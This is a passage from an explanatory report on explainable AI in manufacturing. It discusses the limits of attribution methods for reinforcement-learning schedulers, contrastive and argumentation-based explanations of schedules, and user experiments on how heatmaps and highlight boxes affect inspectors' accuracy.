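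Studies with human planners still seem to be missing. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) describes a scheduler trained for a coating process in which breakdowns occur and setup times depend on the order of jobs. The paper leaves interaction with human experts and comparison with human decisions to future work.

### Demand and stock move together

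To simplify the calculation, DeepSHAP assumes that the inputs vary independently, but in this factory they can't. Suppose final assembly needs 300 units of product 8 in the next 24 hours and the buffer holds 200, so the uncovered demand is 100. To isolate the effect of stock, the method may raise the stock to 300 and leave uncovered demand at 100, even though it would then be 0. The factory can never be in that state and the training data never included it, so the network's output for that state is weak evidence of how it makes real decisions.

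The eight yes-or-no values that record the station's last product have the same problem. After the first lot, exactly one of them is always "yes", so changing them separately creates states in which the station last made two products, or none. Fischer and colleagues found a few unrealistic points in their DeepSHAP plots and thought dependence between inputs was the likely cause.

### One lot at a time

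Each set of scores explains a single decision about which lot to choose. Explaining only the chosen product at all 103 steps would take 103 × 33 = 3,399 scores. Fischer and colleagues made this manageable by looking at all decisions about a product together, but this method loses the order in which the decisions were made.

Planners often want to question the order of production. In the recorded week, the agent made 33 lots of product 5 in a row, or 1,650 units, and then switched to product 8. Suppose the scores attribute the switch to low stock of product 8. That could be correct for that step, but the stock may have been low because the agent had made 33 lots of product 5 first. The planner wants to know whether the agent should have switched after 20 lots. The scores for the switch treat the low stock as an input and don't explain how it arose, and the scores for step 20 explain only why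 the network chose product 5 at that step.

Like a heatmap, scores can be faithful even when the decision is bad. To find out whether switching after 20 lots would have caused less idle time, someone has to work out what would have happened after the switch.

### Explaining a copy of the network

Fischer and colleagues couldn't apply their tools to the original network because the tools couldn't read its custom software. They built a network with the same structure in a different software library and copied the learned numbers, called weights, into it. The copy chose a different product from the original in 5 of the 103 decisions in the data, or about 5%, although one caption in the paper gives the total as 113.

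An exact copy would give the same scores as the original except for tiny rounding differences, which could change the choice only when two products were almost tied. If the 5 cases weren't near-ties, something else differed. For example, the copy might prepare the inputs differently, or the original might choose partly at random. The paper treats the mismatches as noise and doesn't give their cause.

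Comparing only the chosen products is a weak test. The agent chose product 5 in more than 65 of the 103 decisions, so a copy that always chose product 5 would match it most of the time. A stricter test would feed the same stored states to both networks and compare the unrounded scores of all eight products. If the scores differ, the engineer can compare the networks layer by layer to find where their values first diverge.

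The test should also include states that the explanation method creates. Input times gradient depends on how the output responds to tiny changes, and DeepSHAP depends on comparisons with background states. Two networks can differ in either respect even if they agree on every recorded decision. The number of states tested also matters. If the results match on 300 randomly chosen states, the true share of mismatches is probably below 1%, but if they match on only 30, it could still be almost 10%.

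A factory is in a worse position if its vendor keeps the agent's weights secret. Fischer and colleagues say it can instead train a simpler model on the agent's recorded decisions or train a new network with the same structure. Either substitute may reach the same decisions as the agent for different reasons. Planners who receive explanations of a substitute should know that it is one and how often its decisions differ from the agent's.

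### Three jobs on one machine

A small example shows what a planner can learn from a comparison. One machine has to do three jobs with as little total lateness as possible. Job A takes 4 hours and is due at hour 4, job B takes 2 hours and is due at hour 5, and job C takes 1 hour and is due at hour 7.

The software proposes A-B-C. A finishes at hour 4, B at hour 6 and C at hour 7, so B is 1 hour late and the others are on time. The planner asks why B doesn't go first. In the order B-A-C, B finishes at hour 2, A at hour 6 and C at hour 7, which makes A 2 hours late. The software can show that B-A-C would raise total lateness from 1 hour to 2.

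This is a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this and not that?" by comparing the chosen output with a named alternative. The answer is correct, and because there are only six possible orders, we can check that no other order does better than A-B-C.

Now suppose the planner knows that A's customer will accept delivery at hour 6:

| Order | Total lateness, A due at hour 4 | Total lateness, A due at hour 6 |
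|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| A-C-B | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| B-A-C | 2 hours | 0 hours |
| B-C-A | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| C-A-B | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| C-B-A | 3 hours | 1 hour |

B-A-C is now the best order, and nothing is late. The explanation was correct for the recorded data, but the schedule was still wrong. A planner who took the explanation as proof of a good schedule would needlessly deliver B an hour late.

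The wording of the answer can help the planner notice that a due date is outdated. The planner can spot the error in "A would finish at hour 6, 2 hours after its due date of hour 4", but not in "B-A-C is worse by 1 hour", which leaves out the due date. The planner can then correct the date and run the software again, which is safer than moving the bars by hand because the new date may affect other jobs.

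### Forcing the alternative into the solver

Software can check all six possible orders in the example, but a real schedule has far too many. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes contrastive explanations as reasons against the actual outcome and in favour of another. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns this into a procedure for planning software, which builds a plan that satisfies the user's request and compares it with the original. If the user asked "why not B before A?", the software would add the rule "B before A", search again and report the difference. Here it would find B-A-C, the best of the three orders that put B before A.

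*Why Not?* (2026) applies a similar idea to satellite missions. When an operator asks why the schedule includes an imaging order, the software removes that order, requires a competing one and solves the problem again. If no valid schedule includes the competing order, the software reports that it isn't a viable alternative. It also lists any limits the schedule has reached exactly, such as data storage that is full after an image. The factory equivalent would be a full buffer. The method has not been shown to help factory planners, but it could work with any solver that accepts an extra rule.

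Time is the main practical difficulty. If a search takes two hours, as at the Pfizer site, answering each question could take another two. The solver there also did not prove that its plan was the best. If a second search with the planner's rule gave a plan 0.4 days longer, the rule might add that much time, or the search might have missed a shorter plan by chance. An honest answer would give the difference and how much each plan might still be improved.

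### Checking a schedule by moving and swapping jobs

A quicker kind of check doesn't need a new search. Čyras, Letsios and colleagues (2018), in *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)*, consider identical machines that have to finish a set of jobs as early as possible. They treat each possible assignment, such as "job 3 goes on machine 1", as an argument. Two arguments attack each other if they put the same job on different machines. A schedule is valid if none of its arguments attack each other and together they attack every argument left out, which means each job is on exactly one machine. The planner can also fix decisions, for example by ruling out a machine for a job.

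To judge whether a valid schedule is efficient, the method tries two kinds of change to the machine that finishes last. Let C₁ be its finishing time and C₂ that of another machine. Let p be the length of a job on the first machine and q that of a shorter job on the second. Then:

moving the first job doesn't help if C₁ − C₂ ≤ p

swapping the two jobs doesn't help if C₁ + q ≤ C₂ + p

Suppose machine 1 has a 5-hour job and a 3-hour job, and machine 2 has a 4-hour job. The machines finish at hours 8 and 4. The 4-hour difference is longer than the 3-hour job, so the schedule fails the first test. The software can show the planner that moving the 3-hour job to machine 2 would finish everything at hour 7, which the planner can verify in seconds.

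A schedule can pass both tests without being the best one, as Čyras and colleagues point out. For example, if machine 1 has two 7-hour jobs and machine 2 has four 3-hour jobs, they finish at hours 14 and 12. No single move or swap would finish the work sooner, but exchanging one 7-hour job for two 3-hour jobs would finish everything at hour 13. The method has this limit because proving that a schedule is the best possible can take far too long.

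*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to workers who travel between jobs and tested it with 28 employees of Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities. The study covered field service rather than factory work, but the participants came from the industry and had to repair faulty schedules, as a production planner would. Each answered half of the questions by hand and half with a tool that suggested changes and showed their effects.

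Participants got 54% of answers right by hand and 74% with the tool. The median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71. But the tool also did the arithmetic and proposed improvements, so the results don't show how much the explanations contributed to these large gains.

The study also used the tool to judge answers, counting a schedule as correct if it passed the tool's checks. On one question, the tool recommended a schedule that wasn't the best, and every respondent gave an answer that was optimal by the tool's standards. Another question required moving a piece of equipment between workers. The tool's explanations covered only the changes it could try, and this wasn't one of them. It suggested job moves in a loop, none of which could solve the problem, and only 29% of respondents gave a correct schedule.

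### Simulating the planner's own schedule

If a planner already has a complete alternative schedule in mind, software can calculate what would happen under both schedules and show the late orders, idle time and setups side by side. This doesn't require access to the model that proposed the first schedule, so it works even if the vendor keeps that model secret.

A factory that trains a scheduler by reinforcement learning already has a simulation, because the agent needs one to practise in. In the household-appliance case, an engineer could go back to the 20th lot of product 5, force a switch to product 8 and let the agent continue to the end of the week. Comparing the idle time in the two runs would answer the planner's question much more directly than the input scores could. Fischer and colleagues chose not to use contrastive explanations because they wanted simple reasons for the decisions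 the agent had made.

Simulation can also show how much a schedule depends on things going to plan. If job A takes 5 hours instead of 4, A-B-C loses its 1-hour advantage over B-A-C, and both have 4 hours of total lateness under the recorded due dates. To compare schedules under random events such as breakdowns, the software should simulate both many times, with the same events in each pair of runs. Otherwise one schedule may look better only because its runs happened to have fewer disruptions.

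However, the simulation is only as good as its data. It will reject B-A-C as long as A's due date is set to hour 4, and a missing cleaning time will make an impossible schedule look good. It also tests only the alternatives that someone suggests, so a planner who finds that their own schedule is worse learns nothing about the others.

### Scheduling policies that a planner can read

Instead of explaining a neural network afterwards, a factory could use a scheduler that people can read from the start. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, present a reinforcement learning method whose result is a short program of if-else statements. At each step, the program chooses one of five standard dispatching rules, which are simple rules for picking the next job. One of their programs, with the names of the measures written out, is:

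if 1.00 + 0.79 × load gap − 0.84 × free machines + 1.20 × available operations − 0.84 × job gap − 1.84 × operation gap > 0, pick the job with the most work remaining

otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24 × load gap + 1.66 × free machines + 1.35 × available operations − 1.98 × job gap + 1.46 × operation gap > 0, pick the job with the fewest operations remaining

otherwise, pick the job with the shortest next operation

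"Free machines" and "available operations" are shares of the total. The three gaps are the differences between the largest and smallest machine load, remaining job time and operation time, each as a share of the largest. Suppose the load gap is 0.5, half of the machines are free, 40% of operations are available, the job gap is 0.3 and the operation gap is 0.9. The first sum is −0.45 and the second is 0.86, so the program picks the job with the fewest operations remaining. A planner with a calculator can reproduce the decision exactly and doesn't need a second method to explain it.

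Names can still mislead. Hu and colleagues call the load gap "machine load balance", but it is highest when the loads are least balanced. The planner also can't see why the search settled on 1.84 rather than 1.5, except that 1.84 gave good schedules. Hu and colleagues limited the nesting to a depth of four because people struggle to read large programs, but a full program with four levels of conditions would still have 15 conditions with six numbers each.

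They tested the method on public benchmark problems, where the goal was to finish all jobs as early as possible. The table shows the average gap between each method's finishing time and the best known time, for five of the sixteen problem sizes in the main comparison. The second column shows the result of the best of the five standard rules for each problem, and the fourth shows the best result among several neural methods that build or improve schedules directly.

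| Jobs × machines | Best standard rule | Neural network choosing among the rules | Best direct neural method | Readable program | Conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| 20 × 20 | 20.4% | 18.6% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.7% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 12.7% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

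The readable programs beat the standard rules and the rule-choosing network at all sixteen problem sizes. The network had the same five rules to choose from as the programs, so making the programs readable did not visibly worsen their results relative to it. The best direct neural method did better than the programs at thirteen sizes. The conventional solver, given an hour per problem, beat the programs on all but the largest problems.

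The comparison with the direct neural methods probably makes the programs look better than they are. Hu and colleagues trained a new program for every problem, using 10,000 practice runs that took about 22 minutes on average, while some neural methods can train once and then schedule new problems. With only 100 practice runs, which took under a minute, the programs still beat the rule-choosing network at every size. But if a factory trained a new program for each day's orders, its planners would have a new program to read each day.

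Hu and colleagues also asked a language model, ChatGPT-4.1, to explain a program in words. This explanation is separate from the program, so it can be wrong, although it is easier to check than most. They suggest testing whether the text mentions only measures that are in the program and gets the direction of each effect right. They didn't test whether planners understand the programs or make better decisions with them, but they call such studies a valuable next step.

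Reading a program can show what it leaves out, which is hard to learn from scores for the inputs it uses. None of the five measures or five rules in these programs involves a due date. For the three jobs in the earlier example, "most work remaining" would give A-B-C, which is the best order for the recorded due dates. It would do so only because A is the longest job and C the shortest. If the planner changed A's due date to hour 6, the rule would still give A-B-C.

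## Experiments with inspectors who were shown explanations

Even a faithful heatmap is of little use to a factory unless it helps inspectors make better decisions. Researchers who know which products are defective can measure this by comparing decisions made with and without the explanation. The best evidence from a factory comes from the Siemens experiment by Senoner and colleagues, where heatmaps greatly improved workers' decisions. Two laboratory experiments with pictures of chocolate bars also found a benefit on average, but a highlight in the wrong place made people miss faults they would otherwise have found.

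### 48 workers and 200 circuit boards

In the 2021 Siemens experiment, every worker judged the same 200 photographs using a reference picture and the model's quality score. A random half of the workers also saw a heatmap.

The model simply compared each photograph with pictures of good boards using the structural similarity index, a 2004 formula that rates how alike two images are. The heatmap was an anomaly map, so it marked areas that looked unlike a good board. Workers knew that the model could make mistakes, but nobody told them how often.

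The analysis covers 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years of experience.

| | Score only (22 workers) | Score and heatmap (26 workers) | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Detection rate | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct model outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong model outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | – |

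The gain in balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points, but its size is uncertain because there were so few workers. Senoner and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0 points for this gain and 3.6 to 18.4 points for the gain in detection rate. The difference in speed was not statistically significant.

Workers without heatmaps did worse than the model, and their balanced accuracy would have been 7 points higher if they had accepted all its outputs. Of the 26 workers with heatmaps, 19 beat the model. As a group, the 26 beat it by rejecting fewer good boards, since their average detection rate was almost the same as the model's.

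The main analysis left out six of the 56 workers because they ran out of time. Five of the six were in the group without heatmaps, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers repeated the analysis with all 56 and found a slightly larger gain in balanced accuracy, 8.1 points. The main analysis also left out one heatmap user who performed far worse than the rest of the group. Including that person reduces the gain in detection rate from 11.0 to 8.6 points, which is no longer statistically significant.

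Some of the researchers have an interest in the outcome. Senoner is chief executive of the Zurich company EthonAI, and Siemens funded another author. In *Augmented intelligence*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Senoner and Feuerriegel call explainability "the missing ingredient" for getting manufacturers to adopt AI. However, the team registered its hypotheses and its rules for excluding workers before the experiment, which left less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

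### Five wrong outputs

The heatmap group overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong outputs, compared with 86.4% in the other group. This sounds like strong evidence that heatmaps help people catch a model's errors, but the model made very few errors. It approved 169 of the 172 good boards and rejected 26 of the 28 defective ones:

½ × (169/172 + 26/28) = ½ × (98.3% + 92.9%) = 95.6%

The AI therefore gave 3 false alarms and missed 2 defects, a total of 5 errors in 200 boards. The 26 workers with heatmaps made 130 decisions about these 5 boards and accepted the wrong output in 4 of them. The 22 workers without heatmaps made 110 such decisions and accepted the wrong output in 15. On average, workers with heatmaps corrected 4.8 of the 5 errors, and workers without them corrected 4.3.

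The difference is statistically significant, but the test only accounts for variation between workers. Every worker saw the same five boards, and the model missed a defect on only two of them. If those two defects happened to show up clearly on the heatmap, the result is weak evidence about defects that don't.

Most of the improvement came from the 195 boards that the model judged correctly:

| Average errors per worker | Score only | Score and heatmap |
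|---|---|---|
| Overruled a correct output (195 boards) | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Accepted a wrong output (5 boards) | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Each worker made about ten and a half fewer errors with the heatmap, and ten of those avoided errors were cases of overruling a correct model prediction. For example, a worker who notices an odd reflection on a good board with a score of 96 may reject it to be safe if there is no heatmap. If a heatmap is blue in that area, the worker can see that the model detected nothing unusual there.

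Even with heatmaps, workers missed an average of 2 of the 28 defects. On average, they accepted only 0.2 of the model's errors, so nearly all the defects they missed were on boards that the model had correctly flagged. The experiment is therefore good evidence that heatmaps stop experienced workers from needlessly overruling an accurate model, but much weaker evidence that heatmaps help workers when the model is wrong.

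### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment in medicine in early 2024. They asked 113 radiologists in the United States to check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which were present in 7 of the images. The model again made 5 errors, but in fewer images than before. Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps.

Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without them, while both groups found 90.4% of the images with lesions. Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the correct outputs (82.1% compared with 72.4%) but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% compared with 57.7%). The average radiologist with a heatmap overruled about 4 fewer correct outputs and accepted about 0.3 more wrong ones.

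The heatmaps seem to have made radiologists agree with the model more often, whether or not it was right. That improves average performance as long as the model is usually right. The paper reports no significance test for the increase in model errors that radiologists accepted, so it may be due to chance. Still, the opposite happened at Siemens, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, also found both positive and negative effects of explaining a model's output or showing its uncertainty.

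### Chocolate bars and misplaced boxes

The Siemens paper doesn't report how often the heatmaps marked the wrong place. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments mainly about wrong highlights. The researchers simulated the AI's verdicts and placed the highlights by hand, because a real model wouldn't have produced the number of each kind of error the experiments needed.

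Participants saw photographs of a chocolate mould with 81 bars. Either all the bars were intact or one had a small fault, such as a hair, a scratch or an air bubble. Before each photograph, participants read the AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". They then had five seconds to give their own. Everyone did two rounds, one with the verdict alone and one where a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

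Two thirds of the photographs showed a fault. The AI's verdict was right for 80% of the photographs, and 70% of the boxes were on a real fault. The paper reports the AI's accuracy as 70% because it counts a correct verdict with a misplaced box as an error. Nobody told the participants how reliable the AI was.

The first experiment had 30 participants, mostly students. Müller and colleagues then repeated it with 30 new people and a harder task. They used only fractures, the type of fault people had missed most often, and made the lighting uniform by copying one bar to every position. The table shows how often participants gave the wrong answer.

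| Photograph, verdict and box | Share of photographs | Experiment 1, no boxes | Experiment 1, boxes | Experiment 2, no boxes | Experiment 2, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, "faulty", box on the fault | 47% | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Faulty, "faulty", box in the wrong place | 10% | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Faulty, "okay", no box | 10% | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Intact, "okay", no box | 23% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
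| Intact, "faulty", box on an intact bar | 10% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| All photographs | 100% | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.3% | 12.5% |

Overall, the boxes reduced errors by more than a third in the first experiment and by about half in the second. The detection rate rose from about 80% to 89% in the first and from about 66% to 83% in the second. Participants also answered faster, taking 1.6 seconds instead of 1.9 in the first experiment and 2.2 instead of 3.4 in the second.

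People rarely missed a fault when the box was on it. They missed faults more often when the box was somewhere else than when there was no box, and in the harder task they missed more than half of the faults where the box was in the wrong place. The boxes had no statistically significant effect on errors in the other three situations.

The misplaced boxes led participants to reject correct verdicts. A participant read "faulty", looked inside the box, found an intact bar and concluded that the AI was wrong. The participant relied on the explanation to judge the verdict. This is not overreliance, because the participant overruled the AI.

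Müller and colleagues offer two reasons for this. Participants may not have known that an AI can be right even when its explanation is wrong. Or they may have known this but found it too much work to search the other 80 bars. An inspector who sees a picture of a dog labelled "dog", with a patch of grass highlighted, would still accept the label, because checking it takes no effort.

### Where people looked

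The researchers used a camera to track where participants were looking. Participants took about as long to answer with a misplaced box on the screen as without one, so their answer times didn't reveal a problem. But they spent part of that time looking at the empty box and less of it looking at the rest of the mould.

| Photographs with a misplaced box | Experiment 1, no boxes | Experiment 1, boxes | Experiment 2, no boxes | Experiment 2, boxes |
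|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent searching the rest of the mould | 1.2 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Share of photographs in which people looked at the fault | 85.8% | 75.5% | 74.9% | 53.6% |

Many participants missed the fault because they never looked at it. Most searched beyond the box, and few gave up searching altogether. The length of the search varied gradually from person to person.

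The same shortened search was harmless when the AI raised a false alarm. People checked the box, searched the rest of the mould for about half as long as they did without boxes, and correctly approved the chocolate. Participants can't tell a false alarm from a misplaced box unless they find a fault outside the box.

Researchers had seen similar effects long before these experiments. Müller and colleagues summarise three decades of research on visual cues, which are marks that show people where to look. In a 2004 mammography study, for example, marks on healthy tissue led readers to judge images cancer-free when they contained a cancer elsewhere. Other researchers found the same pattern in luggage screening, keyhole surgery and the search for military targets.

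According to this research, whatever makes a cue more helpful also makes it more harmful when it is wrong. People rely more on cues when the cues are usually right and when the task is difficult. The cue's shape also mattered in a 1993 study of radiological images. A full circle was more helpful than a dashed one for finding tumours inside it, but it also made people miss more tumours outside it.

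### How many wrong boxes are too many

The results of the second chocolate experiment allow a rough estimate of how accurate the boxes must be. On faulty photographs that the AI had flagged, participants without boxes missed about 32% of the faults. With boxes, they missed 1.9% if the box was right and 54.1% if it was wrong. If c is the share of boxes in the right place, the boxes do more good than harm when:

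1.9 × c + 54.1 × (1 − c) < 32, or c > 42%

The first experiment gives a similar limit, about 38%. By this estimate, even a fairly poor highlighting method would help. But the estimate assumes that people react to a wrong box the same way however often the boxes are wrong. If 95% of the boxes were right, people would probably trust them more and miss more than 54% of the faults outside them. If half were wrong, people might start to ignore the boxes, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm.

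Some real heatmaps would fail even this test, such as those in the wafer test by Jia and colleagues that barely changed between images. A factory can estimate c for its own product by checking a few hundred heatmaps of boards with known defects.

The average also doesn't show which types of defect inspectors miss. If the heatmap is reliable for missing components but never marks bad solder joints, inspectors may find nearly every missing component but overlook bad joints more often than before. The factory should calculate c separately for each type of defect.

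### Explanation or pointer

Senoner and colleagues attribute the gain at Siemens to explanation. They say the heatmap let workers check the AI's reasoning against what they knew about the boards. They also say it added no information from the AI's point of view, since the score was the same for both groups. But the heatmap showed workers where to look, which the score did not, and a worker can use a red spot without knowing how the model arrived at its score.

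The chocolate experiments suggest that showing inspectors a location can be enough to produce a gain of this kind. The boxes reduced errors by a third to a half, even though the AI was simulated and there was no calculation behind its verdict for them to explain.

The type of heatmap used at Siemens supports the same conclusion. Without one, a worker has to compare the whole board with the reference picture. The heatmap does much of this comparison for them by marking where the board differs from good boards. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which is about how well people think they understand such graphics and how much they trust them, includes an AI-written guide to a circuit-board heatmap. According to the guide, the map shows where the model found an anomaly, but not why it occurred or which type of defect it is.

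Neither team included a third group of workers who saw the score and a plain mark on the suspicious spot, placed by an expert or by a separate program with no access to the model. Such a group could show whether the gain came from location, which would be the case if it did as well as the heatmap group.

The factory would get the same immediate benefit either way, but the answer affects what kind of heatmap it needs. If heatmaps help by showing workers where to look, they need to mark defects reliably, even if they are not faithful to the model. If workers use them to judge the model's reasoning, the heatmaps also need to be faithful. An engineer trying to find out why a model keeps failing needs a faithful heatmap in either case.

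### When defects are rare

In the Siemens experiment, 14% of the boards were defective, and in the chocolate experiments 67% of the photographs showed a fault. Both teams acknowledge that most production lines have fewer defects. Research on visual search has found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Inspectors therefore probably detect a smaller share of defects in normal production than in such experiments.

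Senoner and colleagues argue that the high share of defects probably mattered little, because both groups saw the same images. That is a good defence of the claim that heatmaps helped in this experiment, but it doesn't show that the gain would be the same size on a line with one defect in a thousand boards.

False alarms may be the main problem. In the experiment, the model flagged 29 boards, and 26 of them (90%) were defective. If the same model checked 10,000 boards of which 10 were defective, it would flag about 9 defective boards and 174 good ones, so about 5% of its flags would be right. On the inspection line that Pfab and Rothering studied, 99% of the flagged items were good.

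A worker who sees one real defect for every 19 harmless red spots might learn to dismiss red spots. But the heatmap could also become more valuable by drawing attention to a defect that a bored inspector would otherwise miss. Neither experiment shows which effect would be stronger.

At one defect per thousand boards and five seconds per board, a worker would need about 39 hours to see the 28 defective boards that the Siemens workers saw in a single session. This is a practical reason to use more defects in experiments. A factory could instead collect data at the lower defect rate during normal work over several months.

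Müller and colleagues point out that high defect rates may be normal at stations where people review only images that the AI was unsure about, and that faults can be frequent in food production.

### Students and online workers in place of inspectors

Most experiments on explanations use students or people recruited online, since factories can rarely spare dozens of inspectors. Even at Siemens, the entire available shift was only 56 people. To test whether untrained people give similar results, Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task online in July 2021. They analyzed results from 430 participants, including a group with no AI help, which the factory experiment didn't have.

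| | Reference picture only | With score | With score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants, balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| Online participants, detection rate | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Factory workers, balanced accuracy | – | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Factory workers, detection rate | – | 82.0% | 93.0% |

The online participants were much less accurate than the factory workers, and even with heatmaps they did slightly worse than workers without them. But the heatmaps improved the detection rate by about 11 points in both groups, and balanced accuracy by 6.3 points online and 7.7 points in the factory. For this task, an online experiment would have estimated the benefit of heatmaps well, but not how many defects inspectors find.

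The online participants also overruled more of the model's errors with heatmaps (79.1%) than without them (65.8%). This adds some support to the small factory result, but both results concern the same five boards.

The similarity probably depends on the task. Senoner and colleagues chose circuit boards for the online test because anyone can compare a board with a picture of a good one. They considered a similar test with chest X-rays hardly possible because healthy lungs differ from person to person. Online results are therefore a poor guide to inspection jobs that take years to learn, such as judging whether a shadow in an X-ray of a casting is a crack.

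Whether a highlight helps can depend on the inspector's skill. Müller and colleagues cite a mammography study from 2008 in which marks improved the results of weaker readers and worsened those of stronger ones. An experienced chocolate inspector might search more systematically than a student and be less distracted by a misplaced box. But the box might also worsen their results more, because they would have found more of the faults without help. The studies of mammography and luggage screening suggest that misplaced highlights can mislead trained people too, but the 54% error rate in the harder chocolate task applies only to students with five seconds per picture.

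### Several faults, and faults of different severity

Each faulty mould in the chocolate experiments had exactly one fault. Müller and colleagues describe a related experiment in which moulds had several faults and the AI highlighted only some of them. A few participants stopped looking for more once they saw a highlighted fault. This doesn't matter if one fault is enough to scrap the product, but it does if the inspector has to list every fault for repair, or if the highlighted fault is minor and the missed one is serious.

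In both the Siemens and the chocolate experiments, a product was also either good or faulty. Inspectors often have to decide whether a visible flaw is bad enough to reject the product, for example when the filling shows through the chocolate. A heatmap could affect this decision even when the inspector has already seen the flaw, because surrounding it with red may make it look worse. Müller and colleagues think that marks in medical images can make an ambiguous spot look more suspicious in the same way. This might help explain why the radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of the model's errors.

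Müller's 2025 follow-up, *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, examines this question with pictures of faulty chocolate bars. Participants decide whether to keep or discard each bar and rate how severe the fault is. These decisions have no correct answer to compare with, so the experiment can show whether explanations make people stricter or more lenient, but not whether they make people more accurate. A factory could reduce any such effect by setting a measurable limit, such as the largest acceptable area of visible filling, and having inspectors apply it before they see the heatmap.

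## When an explanation lets a reviewer catch an error

In the Siemens experiment, heatmaps mainly stopped workers from overruling a model that was right. A factory also needs reviewers to catch the model when it is wrong, and the case for using explanations to help them rests on four premises:

1. The explanation shows the grounds for the model's output.
2. The reviewer can check those grounds against something they know.
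3. Checking takes less effort than doing the task again from scratch.
4. The reviewer does check.

Small losses at each step compound. If each of the four premises holds in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, the reviewer catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the model's errors.

### How the premises fail

An explanation can give the wrong reason for a model's decision. Say a model rejects a good casting because of a lamp reflection, but the heatmap marks a shallow scratch nearby. The inspector finds the scratch, takes it for the reason and scraps the part. Similarly, when a network schedules a production lot of product 8, the explanation scores may rank low stock as the main reason. The planner sees that stock is low and approves the lot. In fact, the network chose product 8 because the station had just made it, and ignored product 1, which is about to run out.

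A reviewer may have no way to check the reasons given in a faithful explanation. An anomaly map may mark a faint shadow on an X-ray of a casting, but an inspector who has never seen such a casting cut open doesn't know whether the shadow is a pore. A planner who reads that the model forecasts 30% more orders because of last autumn's pattern still doesn't know next week's demand.

A second measurement can help a reviewer catch an error. Aharari (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection*, describes a frozen-seafood line where a camera judges the portions on each tray and an electronic scale weighs them, so the two results can be compared. Reviewers also need knowledge to check decisions, and Oppermann and colleagues warn that workers who depend on automation may gradually lose the ability to question its decisions.

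Using an explanation to check a decision can take as much work as making the decision from scratch. If a heatmap colours half of a circuit board, the inspector has to examine half the board. If the model approves the board and the map is blue everywhere, the inspector would have to search all of it. In scheduling, reading 33 scores about one lot may take longer than looking at the buffer and choosing a product. But some scheduling aids do save time, as the tool that Leigh and colleagues tested at Terranova did.

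Reviewers may also skip a check that would have caught the error. An inspector whose last 200 red spots all turned out to be dust may approve the next board without zooming in. A planner who receives the schedule at 5:50 and has to release it at 6:00 may read the explanation and check nothing further. Oppermann and colleagues worry about "explanation fatigue" and suggest that screens stop repeating explanations a worker already knows.

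### Checking the answer instead of the grounds

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, for a single decision, an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation is faithful.

Their main example is a maze. An AI predicts whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and its explanation is a line drawn through the maze. A person can follow the line in seconds, whereas finding a path takes a long search. If the line runs through a wall, the person knows to search for a path themselves. This check works even if the AI didn't use the line to find its answer.

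Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than both the AI alone and people alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than both. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they could see the published results when they did so.

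Both heatmap studies in their list are among the failures. Heatmaps may help more with factory images, because a visible crack under the red spot proves that the part is cracked, whereas a layperson can't identify a bird's species from a highlighted wing.

A heatmap can prove that the model was right to reject a part, but not that it was wrong. A line through a wall doesn't show that the maze has no path, and sound metal under the red spot doesn't show that the part is good. Many participants in the chocolate experiments seem to have taken a misplaced box as proof that the product was good. A heatmap can still help reviewers catch errors indirectly, if they use the time saved on obvious defects to search the doubtful parts properly.

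Recognising an error is also not the same as correcting it. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every correct answer. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would then reach 82%:

0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.82

Someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach only 55%. Correcting an error is easier for an inspector, because if "good" is wrong, the answer must be "defective". A planner who finds that a schedule breaks a rule still has to produce another schedule.

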